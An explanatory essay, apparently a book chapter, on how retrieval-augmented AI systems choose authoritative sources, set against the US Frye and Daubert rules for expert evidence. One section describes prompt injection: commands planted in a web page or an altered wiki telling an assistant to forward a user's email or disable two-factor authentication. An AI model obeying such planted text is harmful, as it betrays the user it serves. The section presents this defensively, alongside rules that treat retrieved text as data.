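# Deciding which sources an AI system may treat as authoritative: general acceptance and reliability factors as rules

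## How a retrieval system comes to rely on a source

In retrieval-grounded AI, which engineers usually call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) answers from documents fetched for the question. Chatbots that search the web before replying use this technique, as do assistants that companies and public offices run over their own files. It lets an answer draw on material newer or more specialised than the model's training text, and it gives the reader a citation to follow. The fetched documents may include a government guideline, a press release and an unreliable blog, so the system needs a rule for which sources to treat as authoritative, meaning that it may rely on their statements without checking each one.

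American courts have worked on a similar problem since 1923. Judges must decide which expert witnesses a jury may hear, often in fields the judges never studied, and they have developed two rules for this. Whether either rule could work for a retrieval system depends largely on how the system handles documents.

### From collected documents to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator (the company or office that runs the system) gathers web pages, PDFs, tables and code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a seven-stage pipeline in which a program first converts this material into clean text and keeps headings, dates and authorship as metadata attached to the text. The program then splits each document into chunks that overlap slightly, so that a passage near a cut keeps its context. OpenAI's documentation for its file search tool gives a default chunk size of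 800 tokens with an overlap of 400, where a token is a word or part of one.

The program then indexes the chunks, usually in two ways. One index matches exact terms. The other stores an embedding of each chunk, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that passages close in meaning get similar lists. If someone asks whether a herbal remedy is safe to take with blood thinners, the system computes an embedding for the question and looks up the chunks with the nearest embeddings. This search can find a page about "anticoagulants" that never uses the words "blood thinner" because, as OpenAI explains in its retrieval guide, it finds similar passages even when few or no keywords match.

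The first search is quick and rough, so many systems add a reranker, a second model that puts the candidates in a better order. Embedding search compares two lists of numbers that the network computed separately, one for the question and one for the passage. A cross-encoder reranker reads the question and passage together and scores the pair directly, which improves precision, according to *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026). The system then gives the language model the top chunks along with the question, and the model generates an answer with citations. OpenAI's default allows at most 20 chunks. At 800 tokens each, the model receives at most 16,000 tokens from the index, the length of a long magazine article.

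These steps don't require anyone to consider who wrote a passage. For instance, the ranking settings in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide let a developer set a minimum score and weight matches in meaning against matches in wording. Both settings concern how well a passage fits the question.

### Where trust enters

Trust in sources enters the process at four points: when someone chooses what to collect, when a program ranks the results, when the retrieved documents conflict, and when the reader gets the answer.

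Collection is the bluntest of these. A hospital might index only its own treatment guidelines, which form a curated corpus, a closed set of documents chosen in advance. A web assistant searches more or less the whole open web. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities (online forums for technical and practical questions) to ten models with web search. Blogs and social media accounted for 29.2% of the citations, company pages for 21.1%, official institutions for 17.5% and research for 8.8%. Between 88% and 96% of the variation in citation quality was associated with which firm provided the model, and Seo and colleagues attribute this to the provider's search infrastructure. That is plausible, but a provider also trains its own models, and the figure alone cannot separate the two causes.

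At the ranking stage, standard pipelines go by similarity of meaning and ignore where a document came from, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out. Their remedy is a source prior, a number that the operator gives to a type of source before any program reads the text:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here sim(q, d) is the similarity between question q and document d, and λ(s) is the prior for source type s. Suppose a page from a firm selling the herbal remedy has a similarity of 0.90 and a health agency's page has 0.70. Ranking by similarity alone puts the seller first. Multiplying by priors of 0.5 for sellers and 0.9 for agencies gives scores of 0.45 and 0.63, which puts the agency first. On a collection of 120 health documents, the method raised the share of good results among the top five from 0.48 to 0.72.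 This test was easier than searching the open web because metadata identified the sources of low credibility, and many bad pages on the open web have no such label.

Even a good ranking may leave both pages among the chunks that reach the model. The model will then follow one, blend the two, or report the disagreement, and unless the operator has written a rule for such cases, the outcome depends on what the model learned in training. Few written rules cover this. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Askell and Carlsmith mention advice on weighting search results of differing reliability only as an example of guidance Anthropic might issue separately. They do ask that the model's confidence follow the evidence, even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. The model therefore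 should not defer to an official source automatically, but the instruction does not specify what would justify rejecting one.

The last point is what the reader sees. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a user study, describes a shift towards answers of a few sentences that hide their sources and don't indicate when the system's confidence is low. Readers can draw a conclusion about the remedy if they learn that a health agency warns against it while its seller calls it safe, but not if they are told only that it is "generally considered safe".

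### Authority and the things people mistake for it

Relevance is how well a document fits the question. The seller's page may fit the question about blood thinners better than any other page in the index, but that is no reason to believe it.

Accuracy is a property of individual statements, so a blogger can be right about a dose that a national agency has printed incorrectly. A system that treats a source as authoritative accepts statements from it that nobody has checked, on the assumption that the source's record and procedures make them likely to be accurate. If the system could check every statement, it would not need to rely on authority.

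Popularity is different from authority, since millions of people may read a site because it is entertaining. A large readership also doesn't guarantee that a retrieval system will cite a site. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a trial of an Icelandic public information service, none of the 287 web-search answers cited the country's most widely used news source.

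A confident or official tone doesn't show that a source is reliable either. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give in industrial plants, states, "Source trust is a provenance property rather than a natural-language property." Provenance here means where the evidence came from, such as a plant sensor, rather than how anyone describes it. This principle is easier to apply in a factory than on the web, where the author of a page usually also wrote its account of where it came from. A retrieval system therefore needs some marker that the author cannot simply type in, such as the domain that served the page.

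Correct citation is probably the most tempting substitute, because a citation looks like proof. But citations can fail in two ways, and Seo and colleagues measured both across 761,495 citations. The answer distorted the source in 30.6% of them, and in 27.1% the source was of an unsuitable type for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. GPT-5, an OpenAI model since superseded, cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misreported its sources 42.3% of the time. The Claude Haiku model in the test misreported 12.3% and used unsuitable sources for 30.1%. A checker that only compares the answer with the cited page will therefore pass an answer that accurately reports an unsuitable source.

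These percentages depend on how the researchers defined suitability. They used a fixed table, checked by specialists, that gives each type of publication a score for each subject area. A pharmacologist's careful blog on drug interactions would therefore get the same score as anyone else's blog on the subject. A language model sorted the sources, though it agreed closely with human annotators on a sample. The 27.1% is best read as the share of sources that were of an unsuitable type, and some of the individual pages may have been sound.

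Citations have a further weakness. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model may generate a statement from its training and then attach a plausible reference. The cited page may even support the statement without having played any part in producing it. In that case, a rule about which sources to admit has not governed the answer, despite the citation.

### Authority over facts and authority to give orders

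AI companies also use "authority" to mean the power to give a model instructions. The two meanings need to be kept separate because a retrieved page can contain both facts and commands. For example, an attacker might plant a command on a web page to make any AI system that reads it forward the user's email, a technique known as prompt injection.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of intended model behaviour, ranks sources of instructions, starting with its own fixed rules, followed by developers and then users. Quoted text and tool output, including retrieved web pages, rank last, under the heading "No Authority". The model should treat commands in such material as information about the page. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies the same rule to search results and documents. Separately, Claude should be sceptical of the content of unreliable websites.

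A user can give a document some authority. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's own instruction files. This authority has limits. In OpenAI's example, a user tells the assistant to carry out the security steps on a company wiki, but an intruder has altered the page so that the steps now include turning off two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and ask before doing that.

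"No Authority" therefore does not settle whether a page is a good source of facts. The model may be right to rely fully on a health agency's page for drug interactions, but that page has no authority to make it send an email. The user can give the model instructions even when wrong about the drug. The court tests concern only authority on facts.

### Admission and weight

Lawyers separate two decisions about evidence that designers of retrieval systems tend to treat as one. Admission is whether a source may be used at all, and weight is how much an admitted source counts relative to others. In an American jury trial, the judge decides admission and the jury decides weight. The jury may disbelieve everything an admitted expert says, but it cannot give any weight to an expert the judge has excluded.

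A source prior is a rule of weight, but in practice it can exclude passages much as an admission rule such as an approved list of websites does, because only a limited number of chunks reach the model. If the limit is 20, a low prior that moves a passage from 15th place to 21st excludes it. A developer who down-weights sources instead of banning them may therefore still be excluding some, without a list that anyone could inspect.

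### Why courts are a useful comparison

The gatekeeper is whoever decides whether to admit a source. In court this is the judge, and in a retrieval system it may be a curator, a ranking program or the model itself. In both settings, the gatekeeper usually lacks the expertise in question and has to decide whose expertise to use. Neither a judge nor a ranking program can check a claim by rerunning a toxicologist's experiments or a drug trial.

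Under the general-acceptance test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), the court admits what the relevant expert field generally accepts. Under the reliability-factor test from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) and Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the judge assesses the expert's method by factors such as whether it has been tested and its error rate.

The general acceptance test (*Frye*) and the reliability factors (*Daubert*) differ largely in how much the gatekeeper must understand. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, says that a judge applying *Frye* could essentially count heads in the scientific community, whereas *Daubert* requires the judge to understand the science well enough to assess it. When *Daubert* was decided, Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists". A developer faces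 much the same choice between having a program look up what a field accepts and having a model appraise the study itself.

Neither test requires the gatekeeper to find the right answer. Two experts who contradict each other may both pass if each used reliable methods to reach an opinion. This suits retrieval well enough, because readers would not see that scientists disagree if the system admitted only one side of every dispute.

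### Where the comparison breaks

Much of a court's procedure for testing expert evidence depends on having opposing parties. The judge need not make findings about an expert's reliability unless somebody objects. Then the party offering the expert has to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. If the judge admits it, the other side can cross-examine the expert and call one of its own. In a retrieval system, nobody objects when a seller's page enters the index or argues for a good study that the search missed, so a developer who copies only the legal test leaves out perhaps half of the procedure.

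Courts also hold hearings, give reasons and allow appeals. An appeals court decides for itself whether the judge used the right legal framework, and it reviews the ruling itself for abuse of discretion. A ranking score comes without reasons, and a reader who never learns that the system dropped a source can't challenge its exclusion.

A judge rules on one dispute at a time, after hearing argument. According to Seo and colleagues, language models with web search handle millions of queries a day, and each query requires many small decisions about sources that no one argues over. A badly chosen prior causes the same error on every question it affects. But unlike a court, an operator can use this scale to test a rule on thousands of old questions before adopting it, and can withdraw it the same day if the answers get worse.

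Under Rule 702, a judge evaluates one expert's opinion on one issue, including whether the expert applied the method properly to the facts of the case. A retrieval system more often grades a whole website or class of publications, because grading every passage takes time and money. A university's domain can host both a careful review of drug interactions and a press release that oversells a study in mice. If the system sets one prior for the domain, both documents start with the same reliability score.

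## The general-acceptance test

The older of the two court tests comes from a murder appeal. James Alphonso Frye confessed to killing a prominent Washington doctor, then retracted his confession. William Marston, a psychologist who had invented a lie-detection test, examined him and judged the retraction truthful, according to the polygraph history *United States v Frye*. The trial judge refused to let Marston testify for the defense, then refused to let him run a test in front of the jury. The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder, and his appeal challenged only these two rulings.

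Marston measured systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure at each heartbeat. He theorized that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes effort, and that this effort raises the pressure. A truthful subject might begin the examination frightened, with high pressure, but it would fall as the questions went on, while a liar's pressure would rise as the questions approached the lie.

Frye's lawyers argued that experts may testify whenever a question calls for special experience or knowledge. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the D.C. Circuit added the condition that the thing from which an expert draws conclusions must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The court conceded that it is hard to say when a discovery passes from the experimental stage to the demonstrable one. It upheld the conviction because Marston's test did not yet have general acceptance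 among "physiological and psychological authorities". In a ruling of about two pages, the court cited neither a precedent for its condition nor any evidence of what the authorities thought.

### What the phrase leaves open

Courts that adopted the phrase "general acceptance" had to decide for themselves what the experts must accept, which experts count, how many must agree, and how to prove that agreement.

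The court in Frye's case could have asked whether the field accepted the principle (fear raises blood pressure), the technique (Marston's way of measuring and questioning) or the conclusion (Frye was telling the truth). A physiologist could accept the principle and still doubt that the technique separates a liar's fear from an innocent man's. Courts mostly require acceptance of the technique. Pennsylvania's rule refers to the expert's "methodology" and Illinois's to a "methodology or scientific principle", according to the fifty-state survey in the *2026 Mid-Cycle Report* (2026) of the New Jersey Supreme Court Committee on the Rules of Evidence. Utah treats general acceptance as one way to show reliability, and requires that the acceptance extend to the data and to how the expert applied the method to the facts of the case. None of these rules requires a field to accept the conclusion itself,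 and a field could hardly do so, since physiologists, for example, have no collective view on whether Frye was lying.

How broadly a court describes the technique can decide the case. In *People v Williams* (2020), the New York Court of Appeals considered a trace of mixed DNA found on a gun. The city medical examiner's office had put the sample through 31 rounds of copying instead of the standard 28, and had analysed the results with its own statistics program. Prosecutors argued that DNA copying was decades old and that the program relied on well-established formulas. The evidence easily passes the general-acceptance test when described that broadly. But a defence expert had sworn that the extra rounds could produce false profiles, and the office had not shared its program with outside scientists. The court ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing on these particular methods,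 but it let the conviction stand because the other evidence made the error harmless.

The relevant community, the group of experts whose acceptance counts, is harder to identify. The *Frye* judges chose physiologists and psychologists without explaining why. Karnow (2026), a retired California judge, discusses his state's version of the rule in *Testing the Kelly test*. He cites a DNA case in which the community was molecular biology and population genetics, then asks who would count if a party offered a medical opinion generated by an AI system. Doctors could report whether they rely on such systems, while AI developers know more about how the systems fail. Karnow thinks courts would probably choose the doctors, but he is not sure.

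Courts differ on how many experts must agree. The New York court requires a consensus but not unanimity, and "some support" is not enough. A comment to Minnesota's rule quotes a decision in which the court asked whether experts "widely share the view" that the results are reliable. In California, Karnow finds one decision in which the court did not require even a majority and another in which it looked for "a clear majority". None of these standards specifies a percentage.

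Judges infer acceptance from textbooks, articles, laboratory standards, testimony and earlier rulings, rather than by taking a poll. The earlier rulings can be very misleading. The prosecutors in *Williams* pointed out that New York trial courts had admitted the DNA method 140 times. The trial judge relied on ten of his colleagues' decisions, but all ten went back to a single ruling, and the judge in that case had relied heavily on the medical examiner's own validation work. The appeals court held that repeating a questionable ruling adds nothing to it. Likewise, ten web pages that copy one press release give an AI system no more evidence than the press release itself.

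The defence had better evidence. It submitted ten articles and comments questioning the method. *Low Copy Number Typing Has Yet to Achieve "General Acceptance"* was co-written by Bruce Budowle, a leading DNA scientist. Budowle worked at a Texas centre whose laboratory used such testing, but for court purposes used it only to identify missing persons.

### New methods and old ones

Many courts require proof of acceptance only when a method is new. The Illinois rule applies to a "new or novel" methodology and Minnesota's to "novel scientific theory". The reasoning goes back to *Frye*, where the court found it difficult to tell when a discovery leaves the experimental stage. A method that scientists have used for decades has presumably left that stage, and proving this again at every trial would waste time. In California, once an appeals court has approved a technique, trial judges need not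 repeat the full hearing.

The drawback is that an old method may escape examination. In 2018 Florida's highest court ruled that the test does not apply to medical testimony about what causes an illness, because such testimony is "not new or novel", according to Crowell & Moring's *Florida Supreme Court Rebuffs Legislature's Mandate to Adopt Daubert Standard* (2018). The exemption covered the theory that every exposure to asbestos contributes to mesothelioma, a cancer.

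It is also hard to show that a field has changed its mind. Karnow describes a California appeal in which the defendant argued against matching bullets to guns by their markings. Karnow calls the argument particularly powerful, but two of the justices still allowed the technique because no figures showed that a clear majority of the field thought it discredited. Supporters of a new method, by contrast, must show that the field accepts it, so an even split among experts keeps a new method out even though it would not remove an established one.

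Some courts have loosened the restriction. A New York court explained, in a decision on FindLaw, that hearings there are not limited to novel methods. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has allowed a second hearing when a method is no longer generally accepted, according to the Justice Speakers Institute, a judicial education group.

### The polygraph and the bite mark

The modern polygraph descends from Marston's test. Its examiners accept it, but many psychologists outside the profession doubt it, and courts in many places have used *Frye* to exclude polygraph evidence. The judges in *Frye* consulted, or at least named, the outside sciences in 1923, and Marston's test failed. If they had defined the field as deception testing, its members would have been Marston and perhaps a few others, and the test would have passed. The phrase "the particular field in which it belongs" allows that reading,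 since a lie detector seems to belong to the field of lie detection at least as naturally as to physiology.

Courts tended to make the opposite choice with bite marks. Forensic odontologists, dentists who work on legal cases, compare a wound on a victim with a suspect's teeth. In 1975 a California court admitted a comparison based on a presumed bite on a victim's nose, and other courts followed. Morgan (2024) wrote in *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again* that no American court had ever ruled the method inadmissible.

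One reason is that courts asked the odontologists themselves, an approach that lets a profession supply the proof of its own acceptance. *When science advances beyond a previously accepted forensic discipline*, Bowers's critical account of the method, describes how a small group of practitioners served as the "scientific" community under *Frye*. In a 2017 murder retrial, a county judge admitted bite-mark testimony largely because the practitioners had written guidelines, according to *County judge thinks 'bitemark guidelines' show that it is still a "science'* (2017), a hostile but specific report on the blog CSIDDS.

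Bite mark comparison depends on two claims, that each person's teeth are distinctive and that skin records them well enough for a match. Open Casebook's *The Persistent Past* describes how a research team tested both claims, using statistical models and pressing dental moulds into human cadavers, where earlier researchers had used animal skin. A law review article, *The Bite Mark Dentists and the Counterattack on Forensic Science Reform*, says the accumulated evidence shows the method to be "inherently unreliable". According to the article, practitioners replied that some dentists had made mistakes, but that these did not represent the profession and that the field corrects itself. Better training would help with careless dentists, but not if skin distorts the mark.

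*Identification From Bitemarks* (2014), a treatise chapter, reports that practitioners have disagreed even about whether an injury was a bite. Fox News (2015) reported an Associated Press count of at least 24 men whom courts or prosecutors had cleared since 2000 after bite marks led to convictions or charges. The count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many other comparisons were right, but it shows that confident matches have sent innocent people to prison.

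Bite-mark comparison has long had general acceptance among forensic odontologists, but that claim is very hard to sustain if the relevant community also includes statisticians and people who study skin. Defining the community narrowly biases the test, since people who doubt a method rarely make a career of it. Hearing from outsiders doesn't guarantee that a court will exclude the evidence, however. The Manhattan judge in the case that Fox News covered heard lengthy testimony from both sides and admitted it. Michigan's Supreme Court has been warier. It sent one bite-mark case back for a hearing in 1999 and ordered a new trial in another in 2002, after the prosecution's experts had recanted or their opinions had been completely discredited, according to the Michigan Courts' *Bite-Mark Evidence*, a guide for judges.

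### The argument for deferring to a field

The case for the test can be set out in three premises:

1. A gatekeeper with no training in a science cannot judge its methods.
2. The gatekeeper can observe which methods the trained people accept.
3. The methods they accept are reliable often enough for the purpose.

The argument for the general-acceptance test is that non-experts cannot judge between experts, so the gatekeeper should admit what the field accepts. Learned Hand, later a federal judge, made the point about juries in 1901, when he asked how jurors could choose between experts whose opinions rest on "an experience foreign to their own". Bracewell's *'Williams' Tackles 'Frye' and Scientific Evidence* opens with that line. Lawyers still dispute whether judges are equally unable to choose. Edward Cheng's consensus rule, under which courts would follow the expert community and stop assessing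 its methods, is based on the assumption that they are.

A gatekeeper can observe what the experts accept only after deciding who the experts are, and that takes some grasp of the science. For example, a judge has to see that a bite-mark match depends on facts about skin and probability before she will think to consult people who study them.

A defender of the test can reply that this requires much less than assessing the method itself. The *Williams* court could see that published scientists disputed the DNA technique and that few laboratories used it, without deciding whether 31 rounds of copying works. A hearing can also establish general acceptance. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), the same court, the New York Court of Appeals, upheld a finding after a hearing that the approach used by another DNA program, TrueAllele, was generally accepted. The reply seems right for methods that several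 groups of scientists have had reason to argue over. It is weaker for a method that only its practitioners have examined, because the court then has no outside opinion to observe.

Critics also question whether acceptance tracks reliability. Before 1923, courts asked whether an expert's skill had a commercial market. The Maryland Appellate Blog's *The End of Frye-Reed* (2017) argues that *Frye* kept this market test but changed the customers from the public to fellow professionals. Fortune-tellers find buyers because people enjoy the performance, and a profession may likewise keep a method because it brings in work. Meaden & Moore's *Maryland's Highest Court Adopts the Daubert Test* explains that the court saw that an accepted method can produce bad science and that the test can exclude good science that is still new. The exclusion of new science tends to end once the field accepts it, but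 courts that examine only novel methods may admit bad science from an accepted method for decades.

New York's courts discount the views of people with a stake in the result. In *Williams* the developer of the DNA program was also its only user, which the court called "an invitation to bias". *The New York Court of Appeals Returns* (2022) quotes a later passage that calls for support from "those with no professional interest in its acceptance". Taken literally, this is too strict, since nearly every cardiologist earns a living from cardiology, and people with no stake in a method often know little about it. A more workable rule would count support from experts in neighbouring fields who can test the method's assumptions and do not depend on it for income. Physiologists and psychologists were in roughly that position with Marston's lie detector.

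### Where the test survives

According to the New Jersey committee's survey, six states still used the general-acceptance test in March 2026: California, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington. They include four of the country's six most populous states. Washington is easy to misclassify because its rule has the same text as the original federal rule, and the acceptance requirement appears only in court decisions. Utah is a partial case, and its rule may change. A proposed amendment had returned from public comment by May 2026, according to the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence's *URE Committee Agenda and Materials* (2026).

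The list was longer in 2003, when Moreno counted more than a dozen such states in *Eyes Wide Shut*. *Admissibility of Expert Testimony in All 50 States* (2018), a chart that the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer has since updated, records that Arizona left the list in 2012, the District of Columbia (where Frye stood trial) in 2016, and Maryland in 2020. Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed *Frye* in October 2018 and abandoned it seven months later. New Jersey adopted the *Daubert* factors for civil cases in 2018 and for criminal cases in 2023, though its courts decline to follow all the federal case law.

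Maryland's judges said they adopted *Daubert* because their version of *Frye* had absorbed so much of it over the years that courts were doing the same analysis twice. Elsewhere the pressure to switch has often been political. According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, insurers and manufacturers lobby for *Daubert* because they expect it to favour defendants, and plaintiffs' lawyers oppose it for the same reason. The number of states that have switched is therefore poor evidence of which test better identifies reliable science.

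## The reliability-factor test

The test that replaced *Frye* in the federal courts comes from a lawsuit over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller had serious birth defects, and their families blamed the drug, which both mothers had taken during pregnancy. An expert for the manufacturer, Merrell Dow, had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients. None of the studies had found that Bendectin caused birth defects, and the families did not dispute this account. Their own eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published data.

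A reanalysis applies new calculations to data other researchers collected. The original studies compared children whose mothers took Bendectin with children whose mothers did not. An analyst could regroup the same mothers by the week they took the drug, and might find a harm that did not show in the overall average. But an analyst who tries enough groupings will find an apparent harm by chance, so a judge needs to know how the analyst chose them.

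The trial judge excluded the families' experts under *Frye* because scientists had not generally accepted their methods of proving what causes a birth defect, and Merrell Dow won without a trial. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that general acceptance could no longer be the sole test. The Federal Rules of Evidence had taken effect in 1975, and Rule 702 then allowed a qualified expert to testify whenever specialised knowledge would "assist" the jury. It did not mention general acceptance. The justices also thought that such a rigid requirement would conflict with the Rules' "liberal thrust", meaning their relaxed approach to opinion evidence.

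The rule's text alone does not settle whether *Frye* still applies, since Washington's courts still apply it under a rule with the same wording. The Court reasoned that testimony counts as "scientific knowledge" only if the expert reached it by the scientific method. It told judges to check this before admitting the testimony, rather than leave everything to the jury, and listed five factors to help them.

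### The five factors

Under the first factor, the judge asks whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has. The claim about Bendectin was testable, because if the drug deforms limbs, children exposed to it should have more limb defects than other children. Suppose an expert claimed instead that Bendectin harms only children with a susceptibility that no examination can detect. No comparison could count against that claim, so it would fail this factor.

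Peer review is other scientists' review of a paper, usually before a journal publishes it. Unlike the original Bendectin studies, the families' reanalysis had not been peer reviewed. The Court treated publication as helpful but not essential, because sound work may be too new to have been published or may concern something that few people study. The National Academies cite a 2017 appeal in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, faulted a judge for giving too much weight to the lack of publication. The Ninth Circuit noted that rare diseases do not prompt many published studies.

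A technique's error rate is how often it gives the wrong answer. One of the Court's examples was voice identification, in which an examiner compares visual records of two voices. Suppose the technique wrongly reports a match for 1 in 100 pairs of different speakers. That may be an acceptable risk if the police compare a recording with the voice of one suspect. But if they compare it with 5,000 stored voices, they should expect about 50 false matches (5,000 × 0.01) and at most one true match. A judge therefore has to consider both the error rate and how the police used the technique.

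Controlling standards are rules for how practitioners carry out a technique. In *Williams*, the New York DNA case, the laboratory ran extra copying rounds, and the defence could compare them with the standard number.

General acceptance, which was the whole test under *Frye*, is now one of five factors. Wide acceptance counts in a method's favour, and a judge may be sceptical of a well-known technique that has attracted little support. But under *Daubert* a judge could not exclude the Bendectin reanalysis merely because most epidemiologists would not have done it that way.

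The Court called the list flexible and left judges free to add to it. The Ninth Circuit added a factor in 1995, when the Bendectin case came back to it. It asked whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit, because independent research must normally satisfy funders and institutions that have no stake in the verdict. The families' experts had prepared theirs for the litigation. They could still show that their work was reliable by explaining exactly how they reached their conclusions and pointing to a journal article or similar source showing that at least "a recognized minority" of scientists work this way. This is a much lower standard than the consensus New York requires under *Frye*. The experts failed to meet it because they had given the court only their qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances that the work was reliable, and the families lost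 again.

The independence factor doesn't suit every question. A scientist can study whether a drug causes birth defects long before anyone sues, but a doctor can investigate what injured a particular patient only after the injury, when a lawsuit may already be likely. The National Academies therefore apply the Ninth Circuit's concern only to the general question of whether a drug can cause a kind of injury.

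### From data to conclusion

*Daubert* directed judges to evaluate an expert's method rather than the conclusion. It did not settle what to do when an expert cites respectable studies for something they do not show. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician who had worked around PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, developed lung cancer. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice were injected with massive doses. They also cited studies of workers, one of which did not mention PCBs. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. Even if a study in mice is good, a university press release that turns it into advice for patients has the same gap.

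In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to assess reliability from scientific testimony to all expert testimony. A tyre had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger. The family's expert, an engineer, examined the tyre by sight and touch for four signs that the owner had driven on it underinflated or overloaded. If he found fewer than two, he concluded that the tyre was defective. The Court ruled that judges may use whichever reliability factors fit the testimony. For example, controlled experiments may have little to do with a perfume tester's skill, but a judge can ask whether other perfume testers would recognise the method. Nobody had shown that any other expert used the engineer's two-sign rule, and the Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony.

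The justices added that acceptance within a discipline does not show that a method is reliable if the discipline itself is unreliable, and they gave astrology as an example. Under *Frye*, courts had let forensic dentists vouch for bite-mark comparison. A judge can discount such support from within the field under *Kumho Tire*.

### Rule 702 and the burden of proof

In 2000 the federal rulemakers wrote the substance of these decisions into Rule 702, and they revised it in 2023. A qualified expert may now testify if the party offering the testimony shows the judge that, more likely than not, it meets four requirements:

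1. The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact.
2. The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion itself reflects those principles and methods, reliably applied to the case.

The five factors mostly concern the third requirement, which the engineer in *Kumho Tire* had trouble meeting. The gap in *Joiner* fits more naturally under the fourth.

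"More likely than not" means a probability above one half, and it applies to each of the four requirements. It does not apply to the expert's conclusion, so a judge who thinks an expert is wrong should still admit the opinion if the method and its application meet that standard.

This burden of proof was not new in 2023, but many courts had overlooked it. Capra (2024) explains why in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*. Capra is the reporter, in effect the chief drafter, of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the federal rules. To find the standard, a judge had to follow a footnote in *Daubert* to an earlier case interpreting a different rule, Rule 104(a), whose text gives no standard of proof. *Daubert* also recommended cross-examination as the remedy for "shaky but admissible" evidence. Many judges took this to mean that juries should deal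 with a thin factual basis or a misapplied method. In the terms of evidence law, they treated questions of admission as questions of weight. The 2023 amendment put the burden into the text of Rule 702. In May 2026 the committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on doing the same in Rule 104(a), according to its chair, Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

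The amendment also changed the fourth requirement, which had been that the expert "reliably applied" the method. Under the new wording, the judge considers whether the opinion goes further than the method allows. Capra had wanted an explicit ban on overstatement, after finding that forensic experts overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. The Justice Department opposed the ban, and other members feared endless disputes over words such as "definitely". The compromise was the new wording and an official note that forensic experts should not claim complete certainty for a subjective method.

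The Ninth Circuit applied the amended rule in *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), where a man blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer. His expert had reached that conclusion by ruling out other causes, but had no adequate basis for ruling out obesity, so the court upheld the exclusion of the expert's testimony. Its earlier decisions had told judges to lean towards admitting such testimony, but it now stated that "[t]here is no such presumption" in favour of admission. *Amended Rule 702 in 2025* (Mickus, 2025) calls this perhaps the most dramatic change in any appeals court since the amendment. Mickus is a lawyer who campaigns for strict enforcement of the rule, but the court's language supports his reading.

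### The argument for judging the method

A supporter of *Daubert* can point to the failure of bite-mark evidence. Forensic dentists will tell a judge that they accept their own method, but if the judge asks for their error rate, they may not have one. This example justifies the reliability-factor test only if the factors indicate reliability, a gatekeeper can apply them, and they constrain the decision despite being flexible.

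Some of the factors indicate reliability much better than others. An error rate measured under conditions like those of the case is close to a direct measurement of reliability, but it is often missing. After a 2017 symposium with statisticians and judges, Capra concluded that virtually all forensic disciplines are subjective and give no indication of how often they are wrong. The other factors are less direct. The Bendectin theory satisfied the testing factor as the Court worded it, because scientists had tested it many times, even though the results went against it. Peer reviewers seldom repeat the experiments in the papers they read. Standards help practitioners reach the same answer, but that answer may be wrong, and the forensic dentists had written guidelines too. The claim that the factors indicate reliability is therefore sound for error rates and test results, but for publication,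 standards and acceptance it is a reasonable guess that the Court did not support with figures.

Some factors are harder for a gatekeeper to apply than others. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who feared that judges would become amateur scientists, admitted that he did not know what it meant to call a theory falsifiable. Anyone can find out whether a journal has published a paper, but it takes more knowledge to see that an error rate from one kind of sample does not carry over to another, or that results from mice given enormous injections are a poor guide to an electrician's health. The best indicators of reliability tend to be the hardest factors to apply, so a gatekeeper short of time or training will be tempted to rely on publication and acceptance. The task is more manageable in court because the opposing party has every reason to point out what the judge has missed.

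The weakest part of the argument is the claim that flexible factors constrain the decision. Capra writes that "there is language in *Daubert* for everyone". The Court did not say how many factors a method must satisfy or how much each counts, and after *Kumho Tire* a judge may set aside any that do not fit. An appeals court will overturn the ruling only for an abuse of discretion, so two judges could reach opposite results on the same method and both be upheld.

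The flexibility is justified, because a rule that required publication would exclude sound testimony about rare diseases, and one that required a known error rate would exclude most practical expertise. But the same flexibility lets a judge reach almost any result. The burden of proof and the four requirements have to provide most of the constraint, and even these have limits. In *Sommerville v. Union Carbide* (2025), the Fourth Circuit ruled, over its chief judge's dissent, that the factual basis of an opinion affects the weight it is given, not whether it is admitted. Mickus regards this as a plain misreading of the amended rule, and it is hard to reconcile with the second requirement. If appeals judges can disagree this much about a written requirement, an operator who gives a language model the five factors and tells it to use its judgement should not expect consistent decisions.

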